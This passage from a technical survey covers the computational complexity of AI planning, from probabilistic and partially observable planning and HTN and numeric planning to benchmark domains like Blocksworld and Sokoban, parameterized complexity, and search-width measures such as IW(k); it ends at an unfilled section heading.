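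A camera can't leave a robot worse off, because the robot can ignore it. Yet when outcomes are uncertain, the complexity of planning rises from EXPSPACE with no observation to 2-EXPTIME with partial observation, then falls to EXPTIME with full observation. The complexity class describes how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists, not whether the agent is worse off, and partial observation allows many more plans.

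### Probabilities

Suppose the blind robot's gripper works half the time, even in the right room. If the robot makes *t* attempts in each room, it gets the package with probability 1 − (1/2)^*t*. Seven attempts per room raise this above 99%, but no finite number raises it to 100%.

The number of attempts is easy to find here because another attempt never does harm. In general, an action can improve the chances in some states and reduce them in others. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every task, whether some plan succeeds with at least a given probability. The result assumes that the agent has only probabilistic information about the current state and that the number of steps has no fixed limit. A belief state is then a probability distribution over states,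 and there are infinitely many such distributions. A program that has found no good enough plan can't generally determine whether a longer one would work.

The problem is undecidable for every fixed success threshold strictly between 0 and 1, but decidable when success must be certain. Rintanen explains that at a threshold of exactly 1, all that matters about an outcome is whether it is possible, so finite sets of states are enough.

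A step limit also makes the problem decidable. Rintanen cites *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk et al., 2000), which shows that planning for compactly described tasks with exponentially long step limits is EXPTIME-complete with full observation, NEXPTIME-complete with none and EXPSPACE-complete with partial observation. Haslum and Jonsson had compared the NEXPTIME result with their own EXPSPACE result and suggested that planning is harder when the probabilities are unknown. Rintanen more convincingly attributes the lower probabilistic classes to the step limit, without which the probabilistic problem is undecidable.

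Most work on planning with probabilistic outcomes uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied the case where the input lists every state explicitly. They showed that finding an optimal policy in this case is P-complete, which means it takes polynomial time but probably can't be sped up greatly by using many processors in parallel. If the number of steps is limited, a program can work backwards from the last step, calculating the best expected reward from each state.

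If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and planning with a step limit becomes PSPACE-complete. The best action can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and with two possible observations per step, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that the problem is NP^PP-complete if the policy has to be small. An algorithm for this class can guess a whole policy and then calculate its expected reward, a problem in the class PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

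### Agents that cannot share what they see

Suppose the package is so heavy that two robots have to lift it together. Each sees only the room it is in, and they cannot communicate. If one robot finds the package in room 2, the other, in room 1, has no way of knowing. They could agree beforehand to visit the rooms together in a fixed order, but then they lose the advantage of searching separately.

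In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a team of agents has policies that together earn at least a given expected reward. With two or more agents, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, even if the input lists every state and the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. NEXPTIME is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem.

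A single agent can combine everything it has observed into one belief state. When two robots observe different things, a belief state isn't enough for either of them, because each robot's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen. The natural algorithm is to guess a policy for every agent, specifying an action for each possible history of observations, and then check the expected reward. The problem is just as hard even when the agents' combined observations would reveal the exact state. If these agents could share all their observations at every step, they would amount to a single agent with full observation, and the problem would be in P.

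The hardness proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the solver has to cover a square grid with tiles while obeying rules about which types can be neighbours. The width of the grid is written in binary, so 30 digits can describe a grid about a billion squares wide. In the corresponding task for two agents, each receives the location of a random square and names a tile for it. They receive a penalty if their answers conflict, for example if they name tiles that can't be neighbours for two adjacent squares. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

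The list of states has to stay short, so the process can't store both locations in full. Instead, the agents repeat their locations digit by digit, and the process checks one digit from each. The agents don't know which digit it will check, so false answers risk a penalty.

### Numbers and hierarchies

Planning can also become harder when states include numeric quantities, such as battery charge or the weight of a load, even if nothing is hidden or uncertain. Chen and Thiébaux (2024), in *Novelty Heuristics, Multi-Queue Search, and Portfolios for Numeric Planning*, note that plan existence in numeric planning is undecidable in general, which Helmert proved in 2002, but PSPACE-complete if all the numbers are integers within fixed limits. Without limits there are infinitely many states, and a few unbounded counters can store as much information as a computer's memory.

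People have still built useful numeric planners. Chen and Thiébaux tested theirs on the 400 tasks of a 2023 planning competition, with ten minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task. A combination of six search methods solved 315 tasks, while the best of the six alone solved 236.

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from tasks to carry out instead of a goal state. "Deliver the package" might break down into "find the package" and "carry it to the hall", and those into smaller tasks until only actions remain. The designer supplies the possible breakdowns, called methods, along with any constraints on the order of the tasks. Plan existence is undecidable in HTN planning, even though the methods specify how tasks can be done.

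Geier and Bercher, in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, give a short version of Erol, Hendler and Nau's proof that HTN planning is undecidable. The proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with strings until only letters remain. No algorithm can always tell whether two such grammars can produce the same word. HTN methods can imitate the rules of both grammars, with one action for each letter of each word. The preconditions force the actions for the two words to alternate and each pair of letters to match, so a plan exists exactly when the grammars share a word. Geier and Bercher also show that the problem becomes decidable, and lies in EXPSPACE, if the planner may insert actions that no method calls for. The planner can then cut repeated task breakdowns out of a long solution and insert the missing actions directly.

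Ordering constraints greatly affect the complexity. If they fix the order of all the parts, the problem is in EXPTIME. *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (Lauer, Zhang and colleagues, ICAPS 2026) showed that with no ordering constraints, it is PSPACE-complete, the same as STRIPS. The methods then determine only how many times each action occurs, since the actions can come in any order that their preconditions allow.

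This allowed Lauer and colleagues to translate unordered hierarchical planning, in several steps, into a restricted form of numeric planning where actions add fixed amounts to counters and only the goal tests the counters. They proved that a solvable task of this kind always has a plan of at most exponential length. They note that if actions can have numeric preconditions and the numbers can never be negative, plan existence is still decidable but becomes Ackermann-complete, which is far harder than all the classes above.

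Both formalisms can express things that STRIPS cannot. For example, no STRIPS task has "do *a* twice" as its only plan. Repeating an action immediately changes nothing because its effects already hold, so doing *a* once would also reach the goal. A counter or a method can require exactly two occurrences of *a*, or require an agent to earn money as many times as it spends it.

### Comparing the classes

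Comparing these results can be misleading because some inputs list every state and others describe the states compactly. For example, uncertainty does not make planning easier, even though finding a policy for an MDP is in P and STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete. The MDP result assumes a list of every state, which can have a billion entries for a task with 30 facts, so "polynomial time" allows far more computation than it would with compact input. When the input is compact, uncertain outcomes raise the complexity from PSPACE to EXPTIME. They also raise it when the input is a list, since Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that problems with reliable actions can be solved very quickly in parallel.

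| Setting | Input | Does a good enough plan or policy exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Known start, reliable actions | compact | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain outcomes, full observation | compact | EXPTIME-complete |
| No observation, certain success | compact | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Partial observation, reliable actions, certain success | compact | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Partial observation, uncertain outcomes, certain success | compact | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
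| No or partial observation, success threshold below 1, no step limit | either | undecidable |
| MDP | explicit list | P-complete |
| POMDP with a step limit | explicit list | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate observations and a step limit | explicit list | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Numbers without limits | compact | undecidable |
| Integers within fixed limits | compact | PSPACE-complete |
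| Hierarchical, any ordering constraints | compact | undecidable |
| Hierarchical, fully ordered | compact | in EXPTIME |
| Hierarchical, unordered | compact | PSPACE-complete |

### Which row describes an agent on a computer?

An AI agent that works on a computer sees only the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. A download can fail, and a colleague can edit a file while the agent is working. The computer has too many possible states to list, so the input has to describe them compactly. The closest planning problem therefore has partial observation, uncertain outcomes and compact input, and it is 2-EXPTIME-complete. If a plan needs only a 95% chance of success and can have any number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

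In practice, agents have limits on steps, time or money, and these lower the complexity considerably. Littman showed that with full observation, the problem falls from EXPTIME-complete to PSPACE-complete if plans can take only polynomially many steps. With the same limit, the problem stays PSPACE-complete for a single agent with hidden information, because a program can examine the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time, and each branch is short enough to store.

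An agent that chooses one action at a time never has to write out a full plan, but this doesn't help in the worst case. For any STRIPS task, a program can construct in polynomial time another task that is solvable exactly when the original is not. If an agent's first action commits it to one of these two tasks, only one choice can lead to the goal, so choosing correctly is as hard as deciding whether the original task has a plan.

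These results don't tell us much about how hard a particular job is. An agent might have to change one setting in a file that could be in any of a thousand folders. One search command can reduce those thousand possibilities to one. Yet this job belongs in the same row of the table as Rintanen's imitation of a Turing machine, where the agent can never look at the watched cell.

Ordinary files are more like the objects in Merlin, Parikh and colleagues' *Locally Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a model for robots with short-range sensors. The robot can't observe an object outside its range but observes it fully once the robot is close. Similarly, an agent that opens a file knows what it contains, at least until somebody changes it.

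The number of states isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* that hierarchical planning can be NP-complete with at most four reachable states and five kinds of action, even when no tasks need to be broken down into smaller ones. The difficulty comes from interleaving several sequences of actions. With a single sequence, or with no ordering constraints and a fixed number of states, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

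The difficulty of planning with incomplete information depends heavily on whether the agent can safely find out what it needs to know. If one of ten scripts would delete a database, an agent that can read the scripts can easily avoid running that one. An agent that can learn what a script does only by running it may have no safe plan, even though the number of possibilities is the same.

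## Which planning domains are easy, and why shortest plans are harder

STRIPS can describe any computation that fits in polynomial memory, but most domains use only a small part of this power. A domain contains only the tasks that its kinds of action can express, and these may all be easy.

### Taking towers apart

Blocksworld is the standard example of an easy domain in which shortest plans are hard to find. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, count moving a block as one action instead of two. With *m* blocks, moving every block to the table and then building the goal arrangement takes at most 2*m* moves, and a program can write out this plan in time proportional to the size of the task.

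Such a plan can waste moves, because some blocks could have gone straight to their final positions. Gupta and Nau give a better program, which repeats the following steps until it reaches the goal:

1. If a clear block can go straight onto the block where it belongs, and that block is already in its final position, move it there.
2. Otherwise, if a clear block is out of place and the goal does not put it on another block, move it to the table.
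3. Otherwise, pick any clear block that is out of place and move it to the table.

A block that moves in step 1 or 2 never has to move again. Only step 3 adds a move, because the block will have to leave the table later. If *w* blocks are out of place at the start, every plan has at least *w* moves, and this program uses at most 2*w*. A shortest plan has *w* + *r* moves, where *r* is the smallest number of times the program can use step 3.

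The choice of block in step 3 is what makes shortest plans hard to find. One of Gupta and Nau's examples has five blocks:

| | First tower, top to bottom | Second tower, top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | D, E |
| Goal | A, E, B | D, C |

C is already in place, so at least four blocks have to move. A and D are clear, but neither can go to its final position yet, because A belongs on E, which is under D, and D belongs on C, which is under A and B. The program has to move either A or D to the table.

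If the program moves A first, it can then move B to the table, D onto C, E onto B, and A onto E, for a total of five moves. If it moves D first, it still has to move A to the table, because A has to end up above B, where it is now, but with E in between. That plan takes six moves.

Gupta and Nau call these situations deadlocks. A and D block each other, and A also blocks itself. Moving A resolves both deadlocks, but moving D resolves only the first. Trying both options is easy with five blocks, but a large task can have hundreds of overlapping deadlocks, and a shortest plan must resolve them all with as few extra moves as possible.

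Finding a shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard. Gupta and Nau show this by translating the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-complete, into Blocksworld. That problem asks for the fewest arrows to remove from a network so that no route leads back to where it started.

Researchers had mostly used Blocksworld to study a different difficulty, in which achieving one goal undoes another. In Sussman's anomaly, C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that puts A on B first has to take A off again to move B. But this task contains no deadlock, and Gupta and Nau's program solves it in three moves, the minimum. Gupta and Nau attribute the hardness of Blocksworld to helpful side effects. An action that serves one goal can make others easier to achieve, and the best combination of actions is hard to find when different actions help with different goals.

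Finding a good plan is much easier than finding the shortest one. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, describe programs that solve problems with ten thousand blocks in a second, and their plans are on average well under twice the minimum length. But Helmert (2006), in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, cites a proof by Selman that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee plans arbitrarily close to the minimum length unless P = NP.

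Small changes to the rules can make Blocksworld much harder. Gupta and Nau show that finding some plan is still easy when table space is limited. But if the blocks also differ in size and none may sit on a smaller one, even the shortest plan can be exponentially long, as in the Towers of Hanoi.

### The competition domains

The International Planning Competition is a series of contests in which planners solve the same sets of tasks. Helmert's thesis classifies 24 domains and variants from the first four contests. The first three rows of this summary assume that P ≠ NP.

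| What a program written for the domain can do | Number of domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find a shortest plan in polynomial time | 6 | Gripper, PSR, Schedule |
| Find a plan in polynomial time, but not always a shortest one | 10 | Blocksworld, Logistics, Rovers |
| Not always find a plan in polynomial time | 5 | FreeCell, Mystery, Pipesworld |
| Not always write out a plan in polynomial time, because even a shortest one can be exponentially long | 3 | Airport, Assembly, Promela |

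In most of the ten domains in the second row, a program can achieve one goal at a time. *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation and Manipulation Domains* (Helmert, 2001) shows this for Transport, a family of delivery domains. If fuel is unlimited, no delivery can make a later one impossible, so the program can find a route for one package, send vehicles to carry it along each stretch, and then start on the next package.

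To find a shortest plan, a planner has to coordinate the goals. In the basic version of Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. Suppose the lift is on floor 3. Two passengers on floor 1 want to go to floors 2 and 4, and a passenger on each of those floors wants to go to floor 1. If the lift visits floor 1 first and last, it makes four moves. If it starts with floors 2 and 4, it has to return to both and makes five moves. As with deadlocked blocks, the hard part is choosing which floors to visit twice.

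In seven of the ten domains, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan within some fixed multiple of the minimum length. In the other three, Driverlog, Grid and Rovers, this is impossible unless P = NP. Helmert's proof for Driverlog uses a driver who can walk from a hub to several distant places. From each place, the driver can deliver only certain packages before having to walk back. Visiting every place delivers everything, but the shortest plan visits the smallest set of places that covers all the packages. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate within any fixed factor.

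Deciding whether a Transport task has any plan is NP-complete when fuel is limited. Helmert suggests that a fuel limit restricts the number of journeys, so finding any plan becomes much like finding a short one. The full version of Miconic has no fuel limit, but deciding whether a plan exists is also NP-complete. This version adds rules about who can visit which floors, who needs an attendant, and who must not share the lift.

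The next table gives proven complexities for individual domains. The results for Rovers and Airport come from Helmert (2006), *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*.

| Domain | What the agent does | Is there a plan? | Is there a plan of at most *K* actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | carries balls between two rooms, two at a time | in P | in P |
| Blocksworld | rearranges towers of blocks | in P | NP-complete |
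| Logistics | delivers packages by truck and plane | in P | NP-complete |
| Miconic, basic | takes passengers to their floors | in P | NP-complete |
| Rovers | collects samples and images on another planet | in P | NP-complete |
| Transport family, unlimited fuel | delivers packages | in P | NP-complete |
| Transport family, limited fuel | delivers packages | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Miconic, full | takes passengers to their floors under extra rules | NP-complete | NP-complete |
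| FreeCell | plays a solitaire card game with any number of cards | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Airport | moves aircraft along taxiways | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Sokoban | pushes boxes onto marked squares | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Childsnack | makes sandwiches and serves them to children | in P, by the argument below | in P, by the argument below |
| Spanner | collects spanners and tightens nuts | in P, by the argument below | in P, by the argument below |
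| Floortile | paints a pattern on a floor | not in Helmert's classification | not in Helmert's classification |

Sokoban, Childsnack, Spanner and Floortile joined the competitions after Helmert's classification. (So did a domain that shares the name Transport with Helmert's family.)

In Childsnack, some children are allergic to gluten. The agent can keep the gluten-free ingredients for them, load every sandwich onto one tray, and take the tray to each table once. This is also a shortest plan, because every child needs a sandwich and some tray has to reach every table. In Spanner, the agent walks down a one-way corridor to some loose nuts, and each spanner works only once. A shortest plan picks up exactly as many spanners as there are nuts. An agent that picks up too few can't go back for more, so a careless agent can fail even in an easy domain.

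A domain's class describes the best program that someone could write for that domain, and a general planner may do much worse. For PSR, where the agent restores power to a network after a fault, Helmert gives a simple greedy method that always finds a shortest plan, but these tasks were very hard for general planners at the time. Being in P also doesn't guarantee that a domain is practical to solve. In Schedule, where machines paint, drill and polish objects, the running time of Helmert's basic algorithm is bounded by a polynomial of degree 614,400.

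### Sokoban and the need for room

In Sokoban, a worker in a maze pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there. Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete. Each push is easy to check, so if every solvable level had a plan of polynomial length, the problem would be in NP. Therefore, unless NP = PSPACE, for any polynomial in the size of the maze, some solvable levels need plans longer than that polynomial allows.

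Reversible moves alone do not make a domain easy, so they cannot fully explain the contrast with Blocksworld, where every move can be reversed. Helmert proved that Airport is PSPACE-complete even when every taxiway runs in both directions, so that an aircraft can always return the way it came until it parks. Aircraft must keep a safe distance from one another, and letting one through a crowded airport may require moving many others out of its way and then back. In Blocksworld, the table has room for every block, so a program can clear everything out of the way at once.

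Some of the competition's Airport tasks are based on real data from Munich Airport. Helmert's proof uses airport layouts built to imitate a sliding-token puzzle, so it doesn't show that directing traffic at Munich Airport is hard.

### Which variables depend on which

Researchers have also looked for general properties that make planning easy in any domain. One approach is to describe a task with variables that can take several values, such as a truck's location, and examine how they depend on one another. In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from *v* to *w* if some action that changes *w* also requires or changes *v*. Loading a package requires the truck to be in the right place, but driving the truck doesn't depend on where the packages are, so the arrows run only from the truck to the packages. A planner can therefore choose the packages' routes first and fill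 in the driving later.

A task can be hard even when its causal graph has this simple shape. Suppose a truck can only drive forwards, along a road that repeatedly splits into left and right branches that then rejoin. Each branch has one stop, and each customer will accept a delivery at any of three stops. The causal graph is a star, with arrows from the truck to each customer. But if each split represents a variable, with left for true and right for false, finding a route that serves every customer amounts to solving 3SAT.

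Bäckström's *Parameterising the Complexity of Planning by the Number of Paths* lists other simple causal graph shapes for which planning is still NP-hard, including a single chain of variables. Planning for Jonsson and colleagues' nested loops, described earlier, is PSPACE-complete even though their causal graphs contain no cycles. The known easy cases usually also limit the number of values per variable or the number of arrows at each variable in the graph.

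Bäckström's own results depend on limiting the number of ways each variable can get from its starting value to its goal value. This number can be very large. With 30 splits in the road, for example, the truck has more than a billion routes. If every variable has only a few ways to reach its goal value, and the causal graph has no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored, an algorithm can find the length of a shortest plan quickly. For other causal graphs, the running time also depends on the number of values per variable and on how far the graph is from being a tree. These results assume that no variable can return to a value it has left, which rules out a truck that drives back to the depot.

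Causal graphs don't explain why Blocksworld is easy either. Picking up a block changes both the block's position and the state of the hand, so the graph has arrows in both directions between them.

### Restricting the actions again

Bylander's limits on preconditions and effects are one way to restrict actions. Another combines three rules:

- At most one action can set a given variable to a given value.
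- Each action changes exactly one variable.
- If two actions require a variable to have some value but don't change it, they require the same value.

Under all three rules, a program can find a shortest plan in polynomial time. Aghighi and Bäckström note in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* that every other plan contains this one, so it is also the cheapest whatever the actions cost. Dropping any one rule makes finding a shortest plan NP-hard, though a program can still find some plan in polynomial time if only the first rule is dropped.

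Blocksworld breaks the first two rules. An agent can get hold of block A by picking it up from the table or by unstacking it from any other block, and each of these actions changes several things at once. Restrictions on the form of actions can guarantee that planning is easy, but many easy domains don't satisfy them.

### When one number is small

A large task can have some small feature, such as the length of its shortest plan. Parameterised complexity measures running time in terms of the input size *n* and a chosen number *k*, called the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time *f*(*k*) · *n*^*c*, where *f* is any computable function and *c* is a constant. For example, a running time of 2^*k* · *n* has this form, but *n*^*k* does not. When *n* is 1,000 and *k* is 10, 2^*k* · *n* is about a million, while *n*^*k* is 10^30.

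Problems that are hard for the classes W[1] or W[2] are probably not fixed-parameter tractable. Finding *k* people who are all friends with one another is complete for W[1], and covering a list of items with *k* sets is complete for W[2], which contains W[1]. Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues (2013) used these classes in *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* to study how hard it is to decide whether a task has a plan of at most *k* actions. Some of their results are below, beside the ordinary complexity classes.

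| Preconditions per action | Effects per action | Ordinary complexity | With plan length as the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | at most 2 | NP-complete | fixed-parameter tractable |
| none | at most 3 | NP-complete | W[1]-complete |
| none | any | NP-complete | W[2]-complete |
| any | 1 | PSPACE-complete | W[1]-complete |
| any | any | PSPACE-complete | W[2]-complete |

Ordinary complexity and complexity parameterized by plan length can rank problems differently. Planning is only NP-complete when actions have no preconditions, but if each action can achieve many goals, choosing *k* actions that achieve them all is the set cover problem, which is W[2]-complete. When each action has a single effect, planning is PSPACE-complete but falls into the lower class W[1]. Much of the ordinary complexity in this second case comes from very long plans, which matter less once plan length is the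 parameter.

Bäckström and Jonsson had earlier questioned whether plan length is a sensible parameter. A planner can try every sequence of *k* actions, so planning is fixed-parameter tractable whenever the number of available actions is bounded by some function of *k*, however fast it grows. The only hard cases left have very short plans and a huge number of available actions, whereas planners usually have more difficulty with longer plans. Their objection seems right for domains like Blocksworld, but some agents do face the remaining cases. For example, an agent at a command line may need only three commands out of millions of possible ones.

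Parameterized analysis can also show how action costs affect difficulty. Aghighi and Bäckström study whether a task has a plan that costs at most *k*. Without a parameter, this problem is PSPACE-complete whatever the costs are. With *k* as the parameter, it is W[2]-complete if every cost is a positive whole number, the same as for plan length. If actions can be free or have fractional costs, it is hard for para-NP, which contains W[2] and is probably much larger. A budget of 10 allows at most ten actions when each costs at least 1, but even a budget of zero allows plans of any length when some actions are free. Scaling fractional costs up to whole numbers doesn't help, because the budget grows by the same factor.

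### Why "PSPACE-complete" is too coarse

Bäckström and Jonsson argue that complexity theory has disappointed planning researchers because it puts almost every planning language in the same complexity class. STRIPS is PSPACE-complete, as are languages with far more powerful actions, yet most of the benchmark domains are NP-complete or easier.

As described earlier, they write the limit on plan length as a row of ones, so that very long plans no longer dominate the result. If checking a single step is in some class C, the planning problem becomes complete for NP^C, the class of problems that a guessing algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it gets instant answers to any question in C.

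When steps can be checked in polynomial time, as in STRIPS, the resulting complexity class is NP. When checking a step is NP-complete, the class is NP^NP, which most theorists believe is larger than NP. When checking a step is PSPACE-complete, the class is PSPACE. Bäckström and Jonsson use this method to separate versions of PDDL that had all been given the same complexity classification.

The method is less useful for comparing domains within STRIPS. Checking a push in Sokoban is as easy as checking a move in Blocksworld, so both problems are in NP when the limit is written as a row of ones. Sokoban's ordinary complexity is higher because its plans can be extremely long, and writing the limit this way removes that difference.

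## Width and correlation complexity as measures of a single task

Planning theorists have proposed measures for comparing tasks within a domain, and these mostly count how many facts an agent or a search must consider together to make progress. The best known is width, from Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (2012). It is based on a search that throws away most of the states it finds.

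### Novelty and the search IW(k)

Breadth-first search discards only repeats of states it has already generated. The search IW(*k*) discards many more states, using a measure called novelty. The novelty of a newly generated state is the size of the smallest set of facts that are all true in it but were never true together in an earlier state. A state that makes some fact true for the first time has novelty 1. If each of its facts has been true before, but some two of them have never been true together, it has novelty 2.

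IW(*k*) is a breadth-first search that discards every new state whose novelty is greater than *k*. The full procedure, IW, runs IW(0), IW(1), IW(2) and so on until one of them finds a plan.

Each state that survives is the first to make some set of at most *k* facts true, so there can't be more surviving states than there are such sets. With ten blocks there are 121 facts, so IW(1) keeps at most 121 of the roughly 105 million reachable states, and IW(2) keeps at most 7,381. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, bound the running time by a multiple of *b* · *N*^(2*k* − 1), where *N* is the number of facts and *b* is the largest number of actions available in any state. This bound is polynomial in the size of the task but exponential in *k*, so *k* has to stay very small. Lipovetzky (2021), in *Planning for Novelty*, calls it impractical to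 compute novelty values above 2 exactly.

In the three-block task, A starts on B and B on C, and the goal is to have C on A. IW(1) completes the first three steps, which are to unstack A, put it down and unstack B. The agent can then put B on the table or on A. Both options make a new fact true, so IW(1) keeps both states. The agent can pick up C from either state, but IW(1) keeps only the first resulting state it generates, because the second contains no new fact. If B is on the table in the state it keeps, one more action reaches the goal, but if B is on A, IW(1) runs out of states and fails.

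IW(2) keeps both states because each contains a pair of facts that the other lacks. "The hand holds C and A is clear" is true only in the state where B is on the table, and "the hand holds C and B is on A" is true only in the other. IW(2) therefore finds the plan whatever order it tries the actions in.

### From novelty to width

Width tells us how large *k* must be for IW(*k*) to be certain of finding a shortest plan. The definition uses a sequence of sets of facts, *t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ, that meets three conditions:

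- All the facts in *t*₀ are true at the start.
- Every shortest plan for making *t*ᵢ true becomes a shortest plan for *t*ᵢ₊₁ when the agent adds one suitable action.
- Every shortest plan for *t*ₘ is also a shortest plan for the goal.

The width of the task is the smallest *k* for which such a sequence exists with no set larger than *k*.

The word "every" matters because the search may find any of the shortest plans for *t*ᵢ first. Whichever it finds, the resulting state is the first to make *t*ᵢ true, so IW(*k*) keeps it. One more action then makes *t*ᵢ₊₁ true, and the search can continue in this way to the goal.

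Song and colleagues give this sequence for the three-block task:

| Actions taken | Facts in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | A is clear |
| 1 | the hand holds A |
| 2 | A is on the table |
| 3 | the hand holds B |
| 4 | B is on the table |
| 5 | the hand holds C, A is clear |
| 6 | C is on A |

The set for the fifth action needs both facts, because an agent that has stacked B on A can also be holding C by then. "The hand holds C" is the only fact that first becomes true after five actions, so no other single fact could replace it. The width is therefore 2.

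The effective width is the smallest *k* for which IW(*k*) finds a plan. It is never greater than the width and is easy to find when small, but it can depend on the order in which the search tries actions. In the three-block task it is 1 or 2. Dold and Helmert call the lowest value over all possible orders the optimistic width, which is 1 here.

Researchers also use slightly different definitions of width. Bonet and Geffner let the next set of facts depend on which state the agent has reached, which can make the width smaller, and they give width 0 to any task that takes at most one action. Song and colleagues use a different condition for the end of the sequence. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that their definition no longer guarantees a shortest plan. In one example, the width is 1 by Song and colleagues' definition and 2 by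 the original, and IW(1) can return a plan of three actions when two are enough.

### One goal at a time

Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that in Blocksworld, Logistics and sliding-tile puzzles, any task whose goal is a single fact has width at most 2, however many objects it contains. To put block *x* on block *y*, for example, the search needs to consider at most two facts together, such as "the hand holds *x*" and "*y* is clear".

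They also split tasks from 37 competition domains and variants into 37,921 tasks with one goal fact each. Averaged over the domains, the effective width was 1 for 37% of these tasks, 2 for 51%, and higher for 12%. IW solved 34,627 of the tasks, and ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762. More than half of the tasks came from one easy domain, VisitAll, where an agent has to visit the squares of a grid, but IW also solved about 80% of the other tasks.

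Width can grow without limit when a task has several goals. Bonet and Geffner give the example of an agent that carries packages across a grid to a target square, one at a time. Three facts can record the positions of only three packages, so any three facts that are true after the fourth delivery could have been true earlier, with fewer packages delivered. A search that tracks only three facts at a time therefore can't detect the fourth delivery as progress. Blocksworld with arbitrary goals also has unbounded width unless P = NP, because if its width were bounded, IW(*k*) with some fixed *k* would find shortest plans in polynomial time.

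A planner can avoid this growth by splitting the task. Lipovetzky and Geffner's Serialized Iterated Width (SIW) runs IW until it achieves one more goal fact without losing the earlier ones, then runs IW again from the state it has reached. SIW solved 819 of 1,150 full competition tasks, while a standard search guided by estimates of the distance to the goal solved 789.

The plans are no longer guaranteed to be shortest, and SIW can also commit to a dead end. It solved only 3 of 30 Sokoban tasks, compared with 23 for the standard search. Goals that are easy to achieve alone can be hard to achieve together. In Floortile, robots can't drive over tiles they have painted, so painting in the wrong order can block the way to the remaining tiles. SIW solved none of the 20 full Floortile tasks, even though 96% of the single goals had effective width 1.

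Better subgoals can help. Bonet and Geffner write them as short rules called sketches, such as "reduce the number of undelivered packages". This table gives the width of the hardest remaining subtask in the package example:

| Subgoals supplied | One package | Any number of packages |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | unbounded |
| pick up a package | 1 | unbounded |
| deliver one more package | 2 | 2 |
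| both of these | 1 | 1 |
| both, plus every step towards the package or the target | 0 | 0 |

If the agent has to find and deliver a package in one search, the search must track the positions of both the agent and the package. Once "pick up a package" is a subgoal, the search only has to track the agent's position. In the last row, the rules specify every step, so no search is left. Lipovetzky reports that suitable hand-written subgoals also reduce the width of Floortile and Childsnack to 1.

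These results make width useful for thinking about agents, because two agents can face different widths on the same task if one already knows good subgoals. But the width of the subtasks doesn't measure how many there are. Bonet and Geffner's rules for the Towers of Hanoi specify every move, so the width is 0, yet solving the puzzle with *n* discs still takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.

### Why many domains have small width

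Bonet and Geffner asked whether small widths come from the domains themselves or from how people encode them. Their answer relies on general policies, which are rules for choosing actions that solve every task in a class. For example, to clear a block *x*, an agent can repeatedly pick up the top block above *x* and put it on the table. This policy gives a shortest plan for a tower of any height.

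An agent following this policy passes through states that can each be identified by a single fact, such as "the hand holds the top block" and then "the top block is on the table". The quickest way to make each of these facts true is to do what the policy recommends, so IW(1) follows the policy without being given it. More generally, Bonet and Geffner prove that if a policy always gives shortest plans, and sets of at most *k* facts identify the states along its route in this way, then no task in the class has width greater than *k*.

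This explains why width stays the same as the number of objects grows, but width in a new domain is still not easy to predict, because someone has to find both the policy and the sets of facts first. Width also depends on how the task is written down. Moving an agent around a grid has width 1 if one fact gives the agent's square, but width 2 if one fact gives its row and another gives its column.

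### Correlation complexity

Width concerns a search that starts at the beginning of a task, while correlation complexity, which Seipp and colleagues introduced in 2016, concerns an agent that follows a score. The score of a state, called a potential heuristic, is a sum of weights. Each weight is attached to a set of facts and counts only when all the facts in the set are true. The heuristic's dimension is the size of the largest set with a nonzero weight.

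The agent always takes an action that lowers the score. Two conditions ensure that this works from every state that the agent can reach and from which it can still achieve the goal:

- Unless the goal already holds, at least one action lowers the score.
- No action that lowers the score leads to a dead end.

An agent with such a score never has to backtrack. The correlation complexity of a task is the smallest dimension for which some choice of weights produces such a score. If it is 1, the agent can judge each fact separately, but if it is 2, the value of some facts depends on others. Correlation complexity does not measure how hard it is to find the weights.

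Dold and Helmert use a binary counter and a task with a shortcut to show that neither measure is always larger than the other.

### A three-bit counter

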